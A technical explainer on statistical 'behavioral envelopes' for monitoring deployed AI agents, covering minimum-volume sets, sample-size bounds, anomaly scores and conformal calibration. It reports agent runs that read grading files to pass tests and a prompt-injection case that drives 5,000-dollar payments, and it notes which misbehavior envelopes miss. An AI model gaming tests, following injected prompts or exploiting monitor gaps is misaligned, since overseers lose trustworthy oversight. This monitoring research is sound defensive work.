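# Statistical estimation of behavioral envelopes for deployed AI agents

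## What is a behavioral envelope for an AI agent?

A behavioral envelope is a region that contains most of an AI agent's normal behavior and as little else as possible. An operator estimates it from records of the agent's past work. Monitoring software then passes each new run that falls inside the region, while a run outside it leads to an alarm, a block or a review by a person. Statisticians call the ideal region a minimum-volume set. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (Clémençon and Thomas, 2017) credits Einmahl and Mason (1992) and Polonik (1997) with introducing it.

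### Agents, sessions and representations

An agent here is a language model that uses tools over several steps to carry out a task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. The software around the model, called the harness, passes these calls on and returns the results. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. An envelope also describes the two together, since a new harness can change the agent's behavior even when the model stays the same.

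A session is the full record of one run of the agent, including its messages, tool calls, arguments and results. It is also called a transcript, trace or trajectory, but usage varies. At OpenAI, a trace covers a single turn, and a session can hold several.

Sessions are texts of varying length, so an operator cannot draw a region around them directly. The operator first needs a representation, a rule that turns each session into d numbers or symbols. Even simple counts depend on this rule. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a documentation page for its agent dashboard, includes a recorded session with 10 tool calls and a duration of 1 minute 37 seconds. Six of those calls only start, message or wait for subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the task, so the rule could count 10 tool calls or 4. Two subagents also ran at overlapping times, for 24 and 21 seconds, so adding up the agents'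 durations gives a different figure from the elapsed time.

The record of an agent's run may leave out too much of its behavior. *AgentSpy* (2026) argues that a trajectory holds only what the agent reports about itself. The AgentSpy software instead logs the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts, and turns each run into a graph of commands, files and hosts. Among runs that passed all their tests, 7% had read the grading files.

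Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a customer-support agent that must verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most 100 dollars and send a confirmation. The test logs the number of tool calls and the response times. The example used throughout is a similar, hypothetical agent at an online shop, with 20,000 recorded sessions. The representation keeps three numbers per session: the number of tool calls, the refund amount in dollars and the duration in seconds. It doesn't include whether the customer returned the goods. A typical session might be (4, 38, 52). The record is a cloud of 20,000 points in three dimensions (d = 3), and the envelope is a body drawn around most of the cloud.

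### Coverage, volume and the smallest region

Write X for the representation of a new normal session and P for its probability distribution. The coverage, or mass, of a region G is the probability that the new session falls inside it:

P(G) = Pr(X ∈ G)

The operator chooses a target, 1 − α, for the share of normal sessions that fall inside the envelope. The miss rate α is the share that may fall outside, so it is also the false alarm rate. With α = 0.01 and 1,000 normal sessions a day, the operator should expect about ten false alarms daily.

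The operator needs to know a region's size as well as its coverage, because the whole space has coverage 1 but never raises an alarm. The reference measure μ defines size, and is usually ordinary length, area or volume for numbers, and counting for symbols. The refund example combines area and counting. The region has one slice in the plane of dollars and seconds for each number of tool calls, and its size is the sum of the areas of these slices.

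The minimum-volume set M is the smallest region that reaches the target. In the form that Scott and Nowak (2006), in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets*, give it (with their symbols converted), it is

M = arg min { μ(G) : P(G) ≥ 1 − α }

Refund amounts give a one-dimensional example. If larger refunds are increasingly rare, with density f(x) = (1/40)·e^(−x/40) and a mean of 40 dollars, the shortest set of amounts with 99% coverage runs from 0 to 40·ln 100, or about 184 dollars. Cutting half a percent off each end also leaves 99%, but that range runs from 0.20 to 212 dollars. It is 15% longer because it excludes some common tiny refunds and includes rare large ones.

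A density level set starts from the height of the density instead:

L(λ) = { x : f(x) > λ }

On a graph of the density, the level set is the part of the dollar axis where the curve is above a horizontal line at height λ. Lowering the line widens the set. In the example, a line at height 0.00025 per dollar gives the range from 0 to 184 dollars, the same as before.

If the shop mostly refunds phone cases at around 20 dollars and headphones at around 120, the density of refund amounts may have two peaks, and the level set can split into two separate intervals. A refund of 70 dollars then falls outside both, even though it is close to the average. This differs from the usual practice for a single measurement, which Clémençon and Thomas describe as treating a value as more abnormal the farther out in the tail it lies.

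### Why the two definitions nearly coincide

The match between the two sets in the example is no accident. Suppose P has a density f with respect to μ. Then for some level λ,

{ x : f(x) > λ } ⊆ M ⊆ { x : f(x) ≥ λ }

One half of the connection, that every level set is the smallest set for its own coverage, takes a single line to prove. Let L be the level set at some λ > 0 and let G be any rival with at least as much coverage. Write L∖G for the part of L that G leaves out, and G∖L for the part of G outside L. Then

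λ·μ(L∖G) ≤ P(L∖G) ≤ P(G∖L) ≤ λ·μ(G∖L)

The outer inequalities hold because the density is above λ on L and at most λ elsewhere. The middle one holds because G covers at least as much as L. So the part of G outside L is at least as large as the part of L outside G.

For the other half, the report version of *Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) turns the problem into a hypothesis test. One source produces normal sessions according to P, and another scatters points according to μ. The test accepts a point as a normal session if it lies in a region G. Its false alarm rate is 1 − P(G), and the amount of scatter it wrongly accepts is μ(G). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the standard theorem on optimal tests, the best test at a fixed false alarm rate uses the ratio of the point's likelihoods under the two sources. Here that ratio is 1/f(x), so the best region keeps the points where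 f is high enough.

The two outer sets differ only where the density is exactly λ. If the density is flat at λ over a region with positive volume, the minimum-volume set is not unique. For example, if durations are spread evenly between 30 and 60 seconds, any 27 seconds' worth of that range is a minimum-volume set with 90% coverage. Clémençon and Thomas rule this out by assuming that the density is bounded and has no flat parts. There is then exactly one minimum-volume set, up to pieces of zero volume, and its coverage is exactly 1 − α.

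When size is measured purely by counting, a smallest set that reaches the target may not be a level set. Suppose the representation is one symbol that takes the values a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 0.7. No single value reaches the target, so {a, c} is as small as any set that does. But it leaves out b, which is more probable than c, so the sandwich fails. The level set {a, b} is the same size and covers 0.8, so an operator loses nothing by using level sets. The problem doesn't arise in the refund example as long as dollars and seconds are treated as continuous.

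### Fixing the coverage rather than the level

Given this link, an operator could specify either λ or α. The operator has good reason to prefer α, because it translates directly into a number of alarms. A value of λ such as 0.00025 per dollar is hard to interpret without knowing the whole density, which nobody knows in advance.

The level also depends on units. Scott and Nowak note that multiplying μ by a constant moves the level sets but leaves the minimum-volume set unchanged. When the same refunds are measured in cents, their density is one hundred times lower and peaks at exactly 0.00025. The old λ of 0.00025 therefore marks off nothing, while the 99% set still ends at 184 dollars. Scott and Nowak add that if μ is uniform over a large box around the data, the choice of box changes every density level but does not change any minimum-volume set.

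The invariance holds only for constant factors. If the shop records the logarithm of the refund amount and measures length on that scale, the smallest 99% set runs from about 0.35 to 266 dollars. A refund of 220 dollars, which was an anomaly on the plain dollar scale, is now normal because the reference measure has changed, even though the data and α are the same.

### Estimated envelopes and written rules

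Anthropic's limit of 100 dollars is a written rule that requires no data, and a refund of 101 dollars breaks it even if half of all refunds are that large. Formal behavioral contracts for agents set the same kind of boundary. An envelope's edge, by contrast, depends entirely on what the agent happened to do while the operator was recording.

A written rule and an estimated envelope can disagree in both directions. Suppose the shop's rule requires human approval for refunds above 500 dollars. A correct refund of 300 dollars obeys the rule but falls outside the estimated range of 0 to 184. A refund of 40 dollars to someone who never bought anything lies well inside both boundaries, because behavior can be normal without being safe. Coverage, the share of sessions that a region contains, is primarily a property of the estimated envelope. Nobody chose the 500-dollar limit to achieve a particular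 coverage, though one can measure afterwards how many sessions respect it.

Software may look the same from outside whichever kind of boundary it enforces, and descriptions of agent monitoring often don't distinguish the two. Readers can check which kind a boundary is by asking how it was set and what share of normal sessions it is meant to contain.

### How current documents use the idea

Google's *Probabilistic Governance and Telemetry Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes giving an agent a goal and a "behavioral volume", a multi-dimensional operational boundary within which it may reason freely. A separate layer tracks quantities such as an alignment score and a "drift velocity". Kayande published the text through Technical Disclosure Commons, a repository for inventions, and Google's research site lists it as a patent. The abstract doesn't give a procedure for estimating the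 volume from data or state any coverage. The boundary it describes sounds more like a written specification than an estimated envelope.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives more concrete guidance. Its *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* tells operators to collect two to four weeks of metrics for each agent, including tool selection frequency, escalation rates and task completion rates, and to update the baseline on a rolling basis. It also names a tool for estimating the baseline. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Anomaly Detection*, the tool trains on up to two weeks of data and fits a separate model to each metric and statistic, with trends and daily and weekly patterns. It produces one band per metric. Each metric is a time series, so an hourly average can look ordinary even when one session in that hour does not.

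The band also has no stated coverage. The user sets its width as a number of standard deviations, according to a post on the AWS operations blog, but how many normal values fall outside it depends on the shape of the distribution. A band of three standard deviations either side of the mean leaves out 0.27% of a bell curve and 1.8% of the refund amounts above, which means nearly seven times as many false alarms at the same setting.

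The term "behavioral envelope" appears in Sharif (2026), *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, an internet draft that adapts the methods companies use to watch for unusual behavior by human users and applies them to agents. Sharif submitted the first version as an individual in April 2026, and it has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet standards. The draft defines a baseline as a statistical model of normal behavior over a time window. It requires two baselines and recommends windows of 24 hours and 90 days. Each baseline includes the distribution of event rates, the mix of event types, the number of distinct tools, the cost per task and a few more fields. Each new event gets a deviation score between 0 and 1, which is a weighted combination with weights chosen by the implementer.

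The draft specifies a data format and outlines a score, but it provides no full estimator and no guarantee. A score of 1 represents the largest deviation seen during the baseline window, so an event far beyond anything in the record can score no higher than the most unusual event already in it. In the draft's worked example, an e-commerce agent normally makes payments of around 40 dollars, 95% of them through one payment service. An attacker's injected prompt makes it attempt repeated payments of 5,000 dollars to a new recipient through another service. Almost any envelope would catch this, but the example doesn't show how often the same scoring would flag legitimate sessions. A rule that flagged every payment outside the usual service would flag 5% of normal payments.

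Sateesan and Dushku (2026) give a fuller definition for a neighboring problem, monitoring an image classifier rather than an agent. *TERMon* uses eight features of each prediction. Its "trusted behavioral envelope" gives each of d features an interval from the α/(2d) quantile to the 1 − α/(2d) quantile of clean data, computed separately for each predicted class. It flags a prediction if any feature falls outside its interval. Applied to the refund agent's 20,000 sessions as a single group, with α = 0.01 and d = 3, this cuts about 33 sessions from each end of each measurement, so at most about 200 sessions fall outside the envelope. The definition includes an explicit estimator and false alarm budget, but it does not bound the error from computing quantiles on a finite sample.

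Because the region is a box, it can include combinations of values that rarely occur in normal sessions. Suppose large refunds at the shop usually take longer because the agent asks more questions. The box would still include a large refund issued within seconds. A minimum-volume set would exclude it, and an operator might well want an alarm when one occurs.

### Coverage, tightness and relevance to harm

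An envelope can be judged on its coverage, tightness and relevance to harm. Coverage is whether the region contains a share 1 − α of new normal sessions, not just of the sessions used to fit it. Tightness is how close the region's volume comes to μ(M), the smallest possible volume at that coverage. Relevance to harm is whether the sessions someone would want to stop tend to fall outside the region. Coverage and tightness concern only normal sessions, but relevance to harm cannot be determined from normal data alone, however much is collected.

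Sateesan and Dushku set their monitor to a 1% false alarm rate. When it could use several predictions in a row, it reliably detected corrupted model weights that reduced accuracy. It largely failed to distinguish images that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier from unaltered ones, which they attribute to the monitor's eight features not containing the necessary information.

A tighter envelope catches more misbehavior when that misbehavior is distributed like μ. Scott and Nowak observe that when μ is a probability distribution, such as a uniform one over a bounded box, the minimum-volume set is the most powerful test, at false alarm rate α, for telling normal points from points drawn from μ. This result does not cover a fraudster who has the agent issue 40-dollar refunds in four tool calls and 52 seconds, because those refunds are not distributed like μ.

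## How is a minimum-volume set learned from recorded sessions?

The minimum-volume set depends on the distribution P, which the operator knows only through n recorded sessions. The operator can estimate the coverage of a region G by the share of recorded sessions inside it, written P̂(G). Scott and Nowak fix a family of candidate regions in advance and search only within it. Without this restriction, the search could choose tiny regions around 99% of the recorded sessions, which would have almost no volume and miss nearly every new session. As far as Scott and Nowak knew, their guarantees were the first for this problem that hold at a finite sample size.

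### The rule and its guarantee

The rule has three steps.

1. Choose a family 𝒢 of candidate regions and a tolerance φ.
2. Keep every region in the family that holds at least a share 1 − α − φ of the recorded sessions.
3. Return the smallest of these regions, Ĝ.

The tolerance φ must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share and the true coverage differ by at most φ for every region in the family at once. Statisticians call this uniform convergence. A bound that holds only for one region chosen beforehand is not enough, because a search for small regions tends to pick those whose observed share is higher than their true coverage by chance.

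If the sessions are independent draws from P, then with probability at least 1 − δ both of these hold:

P(Ĝ) ≥ 1 − α − 2φ  and  μ(Ĝ) ≤ μ(𝒢)

Here μ(𝒢) is the smallest volume among regions in the family that have true coverage of at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of P.

Both inequalities follow if uniform convergence holds. The returned region has an observed share of at least 1 − α − φ, and its true coverage is at most φ lower, which gives the first inequality. For the second, the best region in the family has true coverage of at least 1 − α, so its observed share is at least 1 − α − φ and it passes step 2. The rule returns the smallest region that passes, which cannot be larger than the best region.

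This argument works with any uniform convergence bound. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) applies the argument to the directions in which extreme observations occur and gets the same shortfall of twice the tolerance.

### What the guarantee costs for histograms

For a finite family, Scott and Nowak's tolerance is

φ = √( (ln|𝒢| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

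where |𝒢| is the number of regions. The chance that one region's observed share is off by more than φ is at most 2·exp(−2nφ²). Adding up this chance over all regions and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula.

A histogram family divides each of the d features into k bins, which makes kᵈ cells. Its candidate regions are all possible unions of these cells, so there are 2 to the power kᵈ of them. The search is still easy because the cells have equal volume. An algorithm can sort the cells by the number of sessions they contain and add the fullest first until the region holds the required share of sessions.

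The shop's refund amounts alone can be divided into ten 50-dollar bins between 0 and 500 dollars, which gives a family of 1,024 regions. The ideal 99% set ends at 184 dollars, but the smallest union of bins that reaches 99% runs from 0 to 200. With 20,000 sessions and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.016, so the rule keeps every region that contains at least 97.4% of the record. The range from 0 to 150 dollars has a true coverage of 97.6%, so the rule will very probably keep it and return it. Both guarantees hold, since this range is smaller than the one from 0 to 200 and its coverage exceeds the promised 95.7%. But because the rule accepts lower coverage, within its tolerance, whenever that reduces volume, the shop now gets about 24 false alarms per 1,000 normal sessions instead of 10.

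More features make the bound much more expensive. Write ε for the total coverage shortfall, 2φ, and ask for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 with ten bins per feature. With two features there are 100 cells, and the calculation is

n = (100·ln 2 + ln 40) / (2 × 0.005²) ≈ 1.46 million sessions

The number is about 14 million with three features and 14 billion with six. The shop has 20,000 sessions and three features, which gives φ = 0.13. Its 99% envelope would need to contain only 86% of the recorded sessions, and its guaranteed coverage would be 73%.

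Anyone repeating these calculations will find different constants in the two versions of Scott and Nowak's paper. In the 2005 report, φ is twice as large as in the published 2006 paper, so the shortfall is φ rather than 2φ. The main theorem of the 2006 paper uses the smaller φ, but the two corollaries meant for sample-size calculations keep the old exponents alongside the new shortfall of 2ε. As written, the corollaries are still true, but they require four times as many sessions as the theorem does (5.84 million instead of 1.46 million for two features).

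Fourteen billion is also a worst case. It pays for all million cells, though most combinations of six measurements may never occur. Scott and Nowak give another tolerance that depends on the record itself, based on Rademacher averages, which measure how well a family can fit random noise. For a fixed grid it is at most

Σ √( P̂(A)/n ) + √( 2·ln(2/δ)/n )

with the sum running over the cells A. Empty cells add nothing. If the sessions spread evenly over just 1,000 of the million cells, this version needs about 47 million sessions for the same ε. That is still far beyond the shop's record, but it is 300 times fewer. On a small, full grid the comparison goes the other way: for 100 evenly filled cells it needs 6.5 million sessions, against 1.46 million for the simple count. In Scott and Nowak's experiments with two features, the simple count also did better consistently.

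### The bound for families with infinitely many regions

Boxes or ellipsoids of any size and position form an infinite family, so counting regions no longer works. The VC dimension V takes the place of the count. It is the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way, with some region in the family containing exactly the chosen points. Intervals on a line have V = 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Boxes with sides parallel to the axes have V = 2d. The tolerance becomes

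φ = √( 32·(V·ln n + ln(8/δ)) / n )

Such boxes in five dimensions have V = 10. With n = 1,000,000 sessions and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.068 and the shortfall 2φ is about 0.135. An operator who aims for 99% coverage is therefore guaranteed only about 85.5%. With 1,000 normal sessions a day, that guarantee allows about 145 false alarms a day, compared with the operator's target of ten. Reducing the shortfall to 0.01 takes about 250 million sessions.

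The actual error of a box fitted to a million sessions is usually much smaller than 14%, because the constant 32 comes from an argument that has to work for every distribution and every family with the same V. For a high target such as 99%, the bound is mostly useful for showing how the required data grows with V. An operator can't determine a particular envelope's actual error from the bound, but can get a far better estimate by testing the envelope on held-out sessions.

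### Moving the error between coverage and volume

The basic rule puts all of its error into coverage. The volume is never larger than that of the family's best region, while the coverage can fall short by 2φ. For an agent monitor this is often the wrong way round, because missing coverage means false alarms. Scott and Nowak therefore add a damping parameter ν between −1 and 1, and require an observed share of at least 1 − α − νφ. When φ is the same for every region in the family, the guarantee becomes

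P(Ĝ) ≥ 1 − α − (1 + ν)φ

and the volume is at most that of the family's best region with coverage 1 − α + (1 − ν)φ. With two features, ten bins each and 1.46 million sessions, φ is 0.005, and a 99% target leads to these figures:

| ν | Minimum share of the record | Guaranteed coverage | Volume at most that of the best region covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 98% | 99% |
| 0 | 99% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
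| −1 | 99.5% | 99% | 100% |

Setting ν = 0 gives the estimator that Polonik studied in 1997, which selects the smallest region that contains the target share of the record. With ν = −1, the true coverage reaches the target with probability 1 − δ. However, the volume guarantee in the last row is weak, because a region that covers 100% of normal behavior may be very large.

High targets leave little room for such a correction. With ν = −1, the required share exceeds 100% when φ is larger than α, and no region qualifies. For a 99% target and ten bins per feature, the operator needs at least 365,000 sessions with two features and 3.5 million with three before the rule can return a region.

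Scott and Nowak tested the damping on samples of 100 to 1,000,000 points from a bell-shaped distribution in the unit square, with a coverage target of 80%. The sum of excess volume and missing coverage was lower with ν = 0. In the one-dimensional refund example, setting ν = 0 also rules out the range from 0 to 150 dollars, so the rule returns 0 to 200 dollars, as an operator would want.

### Choosing the resolution from the data

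Ten bins per feature was an arbitrary choice. With few bins, the family may contain no region close to the true minimum-volume set, and with many bins, the tolerance becomes large. No fixed family can avoid both problems for every distribution. Scott and Nowak prove that the coverage and volume of the histogram estimate converge to their ideal values for any P if the grid gets finer as data accumulates but the number of cells grows more slowly than n.

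That result doesn't tell an operator which grid to use today. The penalized version of the rule considers all resolutions together and returns

Ĝ = arg min { μ(G) + 2φ(G) : P̂(G) ≥ 1 − α − φ(G) }

A region from a finer grid has a larger penalty φ(G), so it is chosen over a coarser one only if its volume is enough smaller to offset the difference. Assigning a failure probability of δ·2⁻ᵏ to the grid with k bins per feature keeps the total across grids at δ.

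The guarantee for this version takes the form of an oracle inequality, which compares the rule with an imaginary adviser who knows P. Let E(G) be the excess of μ(G) over the ideal volume μ(M), plus the amount by which P(G) falls short of 1 − α, with negative amounts counted as zero. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

E(Ĝ) ≤ (1 + 1/λ) · inf { μ(G) − μ(M) + 2φ(G) : P(G) ≥ 1 − α }

where λ is the density level at the edge of the minimum-volume set. The adviser would choose the region with the best balance of excess volume and penalty. The rule does about as well without knowing P, up to the factor in front. This theorem is no longer free of assumptions: P must have a density, and for every coverage level a minimum-volume set with exactly that coverage must exist.

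The factor can be large enough to matter for monitoring. If μ is a probability distribution, such as a uniform one over a box, Scott and Nowak show that 1/λ is at most 1/α. For a 99% target, the factor could therefore be as large as 101, and the inequality would give no useful bound unless the adviser's total were below about 0.01.

The penalties also seem too cautious in practice. Scott and Nowak also tried regions built by decision trees, which split the space into cells of different sizes. They multiplied the penalty designed for the best theoretical convergence by 0.01, because at full size it was too large to give meaningful results. With the reduced penalty, the oracle inequality holds only with larger constants.

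### Estimators based on scores

Many anomaly detectors compute a score for each session and draw the envelope where the score crosses a threshold, instead of searching a family of regions. This is usually faster and more flexible, but none of the methods below has the histogram rule's finite-sample guarantees on both coverage and volume.

The most direct method is to estimate the density and keep the region where it exceeds a suitable level. A kernel density estimate, for example, places a small bump at every recorded session and adds the bumps up. This requires the operator to solve a harder problem than necessary, since the envelope depends only on where the density crosses that one level. Clémençon and Thomas warn of serious computational difficulties even at moderate dimensions. Several methods add a calibration step that secures the coverage, but *On Volume Minimization in Conformal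 Regression* (2025) notes that their results about the size of the region are mostly asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as n grows without limit.

Excess mass avoids estimating the whole density. The operator fixes a level λ and looks for the region that maximizes

P(G) − λ·μ(G)

Every point adds its density minus λ to the total, so the best region is the density level set at λ. In practice P̂ replaces P, and uniform convergence gives a finite-sample guarantee that the excess mass of the chosen region is within 2φ of the best in the family. But excess mass is probability mass minus λ times volume, and the guarantee doesn't fix either term. At λ = 0.00025 per dollar, the refund range from 0 to 184 has an excess mass of 0.944, and the range from 0 to 150 has 0.939. These differ by only 0.005, but the second range has more than twice as many false alarms. The operator also has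 to choose λ, which brings problems with units.

The one-class support vector machine, a popular scoring method, goes back to *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues. It builds a function from bumps centered on some of the recorded sessions. The function is positive inside the envelope and negative outside, and the user sets in advance a bound on the probability of falling outside. For several years, researchers knew that the share of training points inside converges to the chosen value, but not whether the region approaches the smallest one with that probability. *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* (Vert and Vert, 2006) largely settled this for Gaussian bumps. If the bumps narrow at a suitable rate as the number of sessions grows, the function converges to a scaled copy of the density with its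 peaks cut off at a fixed height. Level sets below the cut are then optimal in the limit, as measured by excess mass. The missing peaks don't affect anomaly detection, which only needs the low levels.

Vert and Vert do give a bound for finite n, but it is on the distance between the function and the truncated density. It contains constants whose values they don't give, and the rate they derive from it is always slower than 1/√n and slows further with each added dimension. An operator cannot turn it into a statement such as "this envelope covers at least 98%".

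A support vector machine can also learn the envelope as a classifier. The operator draws artificial points according to μ and trains the machine to tell them from recorded sessions, which puts the hypothesis test behind minimum-volume sets into practice. Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, compared this two-class method with the one-class method on five data sets, with a target coverage of 90% and at most 400 training points. On a two-dimensional set named "banana", the one-class envelopes covered 81% of new normal points on average and varied widely between repetitions. The two-class envelopes covered about 90% with a slightly smaller volume. When the artificial points were placed near the data, the two-class method had the better average score on four of the five sets. A thresholded kernel density estimate did fairly well on "banana"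 but was not competitive on the other four sets, which have between 5 and 20 features.

Nearest-neighbor methods use distance as a stand-in for density, since a session in a crowded region has close neighbors. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets and Anomaly Detectors from KNN Graphs*, Root, Saligrama and Qian (2016) measure the distance from each session to its Kth nearest neighbor in the record. A new session's score is the share of recorded sessions whose distance is at least as large as its own, and a score below α raises an alarm. For example, if only 0.5% of recorded sessions have a distance that large, the score is 0.005, and an envelope with α = 0.01 excludes the new session. For smooth densities and a suitable K, the region that raises no alarm converges to the minimum-volume set. Comparing each new session with the whole record is slow, so Root and colleagues also train a simpler function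 to reproduce the ranking.

For this trained function they state a finite-sample bound on coverage, while their result on volume is asymptotic. After a small adjustment of the threshold, the coverage falls short of the target by at most about

(2/n)·(c + 1 + log(n/δ))

where c measures the complexity of the function class. This looks too good. Even for a score fixed in advance, the coverage of a threshold placed at a sample quantile fluctuates by about √(α(1 − α)/n). With a million sessions and α = 0.01 that is 0.0001, whereas the stated term without the complexity is about 0.00005. The term also shrinks faster as n grows, unless c grows quickly enough to make up for it. An operator who uses this method would be wise to check the coverage on held-out sessions and not rely on the formula.

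Recent work tends to separate the two tasks this way. *Contrastive Conformal Sets* (2026) trains a score to make the region small in a learned representation, then sets the final threshold on held-out data.

### Comparing two envelopes without labeled anomalies

An operator who has learned two envelopes with different methods needs a way to choose between them, usually without examples of misbehavior to test them on. If both have the same coverage, the smaller one is tighter, but often one has both less coverage and less volume than the other.

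The mass-volume curve of Clémençon and Thomas compares the scores used to define envelopes at every coverage level. For a score s that is high for normal sessions, the curve plots the volume of the region { s ≥ t } against its coverage c as the threshold t falls. A score whose curve is lower everywhere is better, and no curve lies below that of the true density. The curve depends only on how the score ranks sessions, so a score and its logarithm have the same curve.

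For the refund amounts, one envelope keeps the amounts with the highest density, and the other cuts equal shares off both ends. At 50% coverage, the first envelope is 28 dollars long and the second is 44. At 90% the lengths are 92 and 118 dollars, and at 99% they are 184 and 212. The first envelope's curve of length against coverage is lower throughout. When two curves cross, neither score is better overall, but we can judge a monitor with a 99% target by the part of the curve near 99%.

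To estimate the curve, the operator needs normal sessions that were not used to fit either score. The share of these sessions with s ≥ t estimates the coverage. To estimate the volume, the operator draws random points from μ and counts how many have s ≥ t. Clémençon and Thomas show that the sampling error of the curve shrinks like 1/√n, and they recommend a smoothed bootstrap for confidence bands, which resamples from a smoothed version of the observed scores. The slope of the best possible curve is 1/λ, so errors in coverage become large errors in volume where the density is low. At 99% coverage in the refund example, one percentage point of coverage corresponds to about 40 dollars of length. With 20,000 fresh sessions, the standard error of the length is about 3 dollars, which is small enough to easily distinguish a length of 184 dollars from one of 212.

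Volume is harder to estimate than coverage when there are many features. If an envelope takes up half of the range of each of 20 features, only about one random point in a million lands inside it. *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (2016) notes that estimating volume from random points works only with few features, and proposes comparing the methods on small subsets of the features. This is feasible, but it can miss a difference that appears only when many features are combined. The curve also requires volumes to be measured with the same μ, so it cannot rank an envelope in dollars and seconds against one in a learned representation, whose volume is in different units.

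The volume may also grow without limit as the coverage approaches 100%, as it does for the refund amounts, so the area under the whole curve can be infinite. *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (2015) proposes plotting the excess mass against the level λ instead. The area under that curve is always finite, which makes it easier to summarize a score in one number.

Davenport and colleagues use a single number for a single envelope:

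(1/α)·max(1 − α − P(G), 0) + μ(G)

with μ scaled so that the whole box has volume 1. Lower is better, and the minimum-volume set has the lowest value. With a 99% target, one missing percentage point of coverage costs as much as the volume of the entire box, so the measure strongly favors envelopes that reach their target.

All of these criteria treat anomalies as if they were distributed according to μ. Davenport and colleagues could check this because each of their data sets had a second class of points that was kept out of training. On a breast cancer data set, one two-class envelope took up 12% of the reference volume and contained 63% of the second class. Another took up less than 1% of the volume and covered slightly more of the normal points, but it contained 77% of the second class, so the much smaller envelope missed more of the real anomalies. Davenport and colleagues suspect that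 their way of placing artificial points near the data mishandles discrete features. This data set has such features, and so does any session data that includes an agent's number of tool calls.

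## How much coverage can a held-out sample guarantee?

The uniform convergence bounds require many sessions because they use the same data to choose the region and to check its coverage. An operator can avoid needing so many by keeping m normal sessions out of the fitting and using them only to set the envelope's threshold. This method, split conformal calibration, dates from 2002, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026).

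### Setting the threshold by rank

The method has four steps.

1. Fit a score r on the fitting sessions. Here a high score means an unusual session, so r could be the distance to the nearest recorded sessions or an estimated density with its sign reversed.
2. Compute the scores of the m calibration sessions and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Set the threshold t at the score with rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
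4. Define the envelope as all points x with r(x) ≤ t.

The shop could fit a score on 19,001 of its 20,000 sessions and calibrate on the other 999. With α = 0.01, the rank is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so nine calibration sessions fall outside the envelope. The "+ 1" matters more in small samples. With 100 calibration sessions, the rule gives the largest score. Using the 99th score instead would give average coverage of only 99/101, or 98%.

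The guarantee follows from exchangeability, the assumption that old and new sessions could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Put the new session's score together with the m calibration scores. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. It is at most t exactly when its rank among all m + 1 scores is at most k, so

Pr(new session falls inside) = k/(m + 1) ≥ 1 − α

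For the shop, this is 990/1,000, or exactly 99%. Ties, which are common when a score depends on counts such as tool calls, can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(m + 1).

This argument would fail if the fitting sessions replaced the calibration sessions. A score tends to be lower on the sessions it was fitted to than on new ones, so a threshold set from the fitting sessions would be too low.

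### A guarantee for good and bad scores alike

The proof uses only the ranks of one number per session, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the number of features d. The histogram bound required 14 billion sessions for six features, while here 999 sessions give 99% coverage on average for any d. The fitting data don't have to resemble the calibration data, as Hulsman (2022) points out in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. The shop could use a score fitted on another company's agent and calibrate it on its own sessions.

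The coverage guarantee holds even if the score is useless. If the score is a random number drawn afresh for each session, the envelope passes the guaranteed 99% of normal sessions, but it also passes 99% of fraudulent ones. Calibration sets the coverage, but the envelope's tightness and relevance to harm depend entirely on the score and the representation. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

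An operator can lose the guarantee by using the calibration sample for anything besides setting the threshold. Suppose the shop calibrates twenty scores on the same 999 sessions and keeps the one with the smallest envelope. That score's threshold is likely to have come out low by chance, so its coverage may be below 99%. The shop should choose the score using the fitting sessions or a third sample.

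### Coverage for the sample in hand

The 99% is an average over all the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one sample, and the threshold set from it may be too low or too high for as long as the envelope stays in use. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that buys one expensive data set and builds a detector on it. The company can infer little about its own detector from the average guarantee.

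For independent sessions and scores without ties, the coverage given the calibration sample has a known distribution:

P(envelope) ~ Beta(k, m + 1 − k)

This follows from replacing each score with the share of normal sessions that score lower. Without ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any score and any P. The coverage of the envelope is the kth smallest of m such shares, which has a Beta distribution. With ties, the coverage is at least as high in distribution. This guarantee requires independent draws, while the average guarantee needs only exchangeability.

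When (1 − α)(m + 1) is a whole number, the mean is 1 − α and the standard deviation is

√( α(1 − α)/(m + 2) )

With m = 999 and α = 0.01, coverage follows a Beta(990, 10) distribution, with mean 0.99 and standard deviation 0.003, which is almost a third of the 1% average miss rate. For the middle 90% of calibration samples, the true miss rate lies between about 0.54% and 1.57%. Operators who use the same procedure on 1,000 normal sessions a day could therefore get anywhere from about 5 to 16 false alarms a day, depending on their calibration sample. About 46% of calibration samples lead to coverage below 99%.

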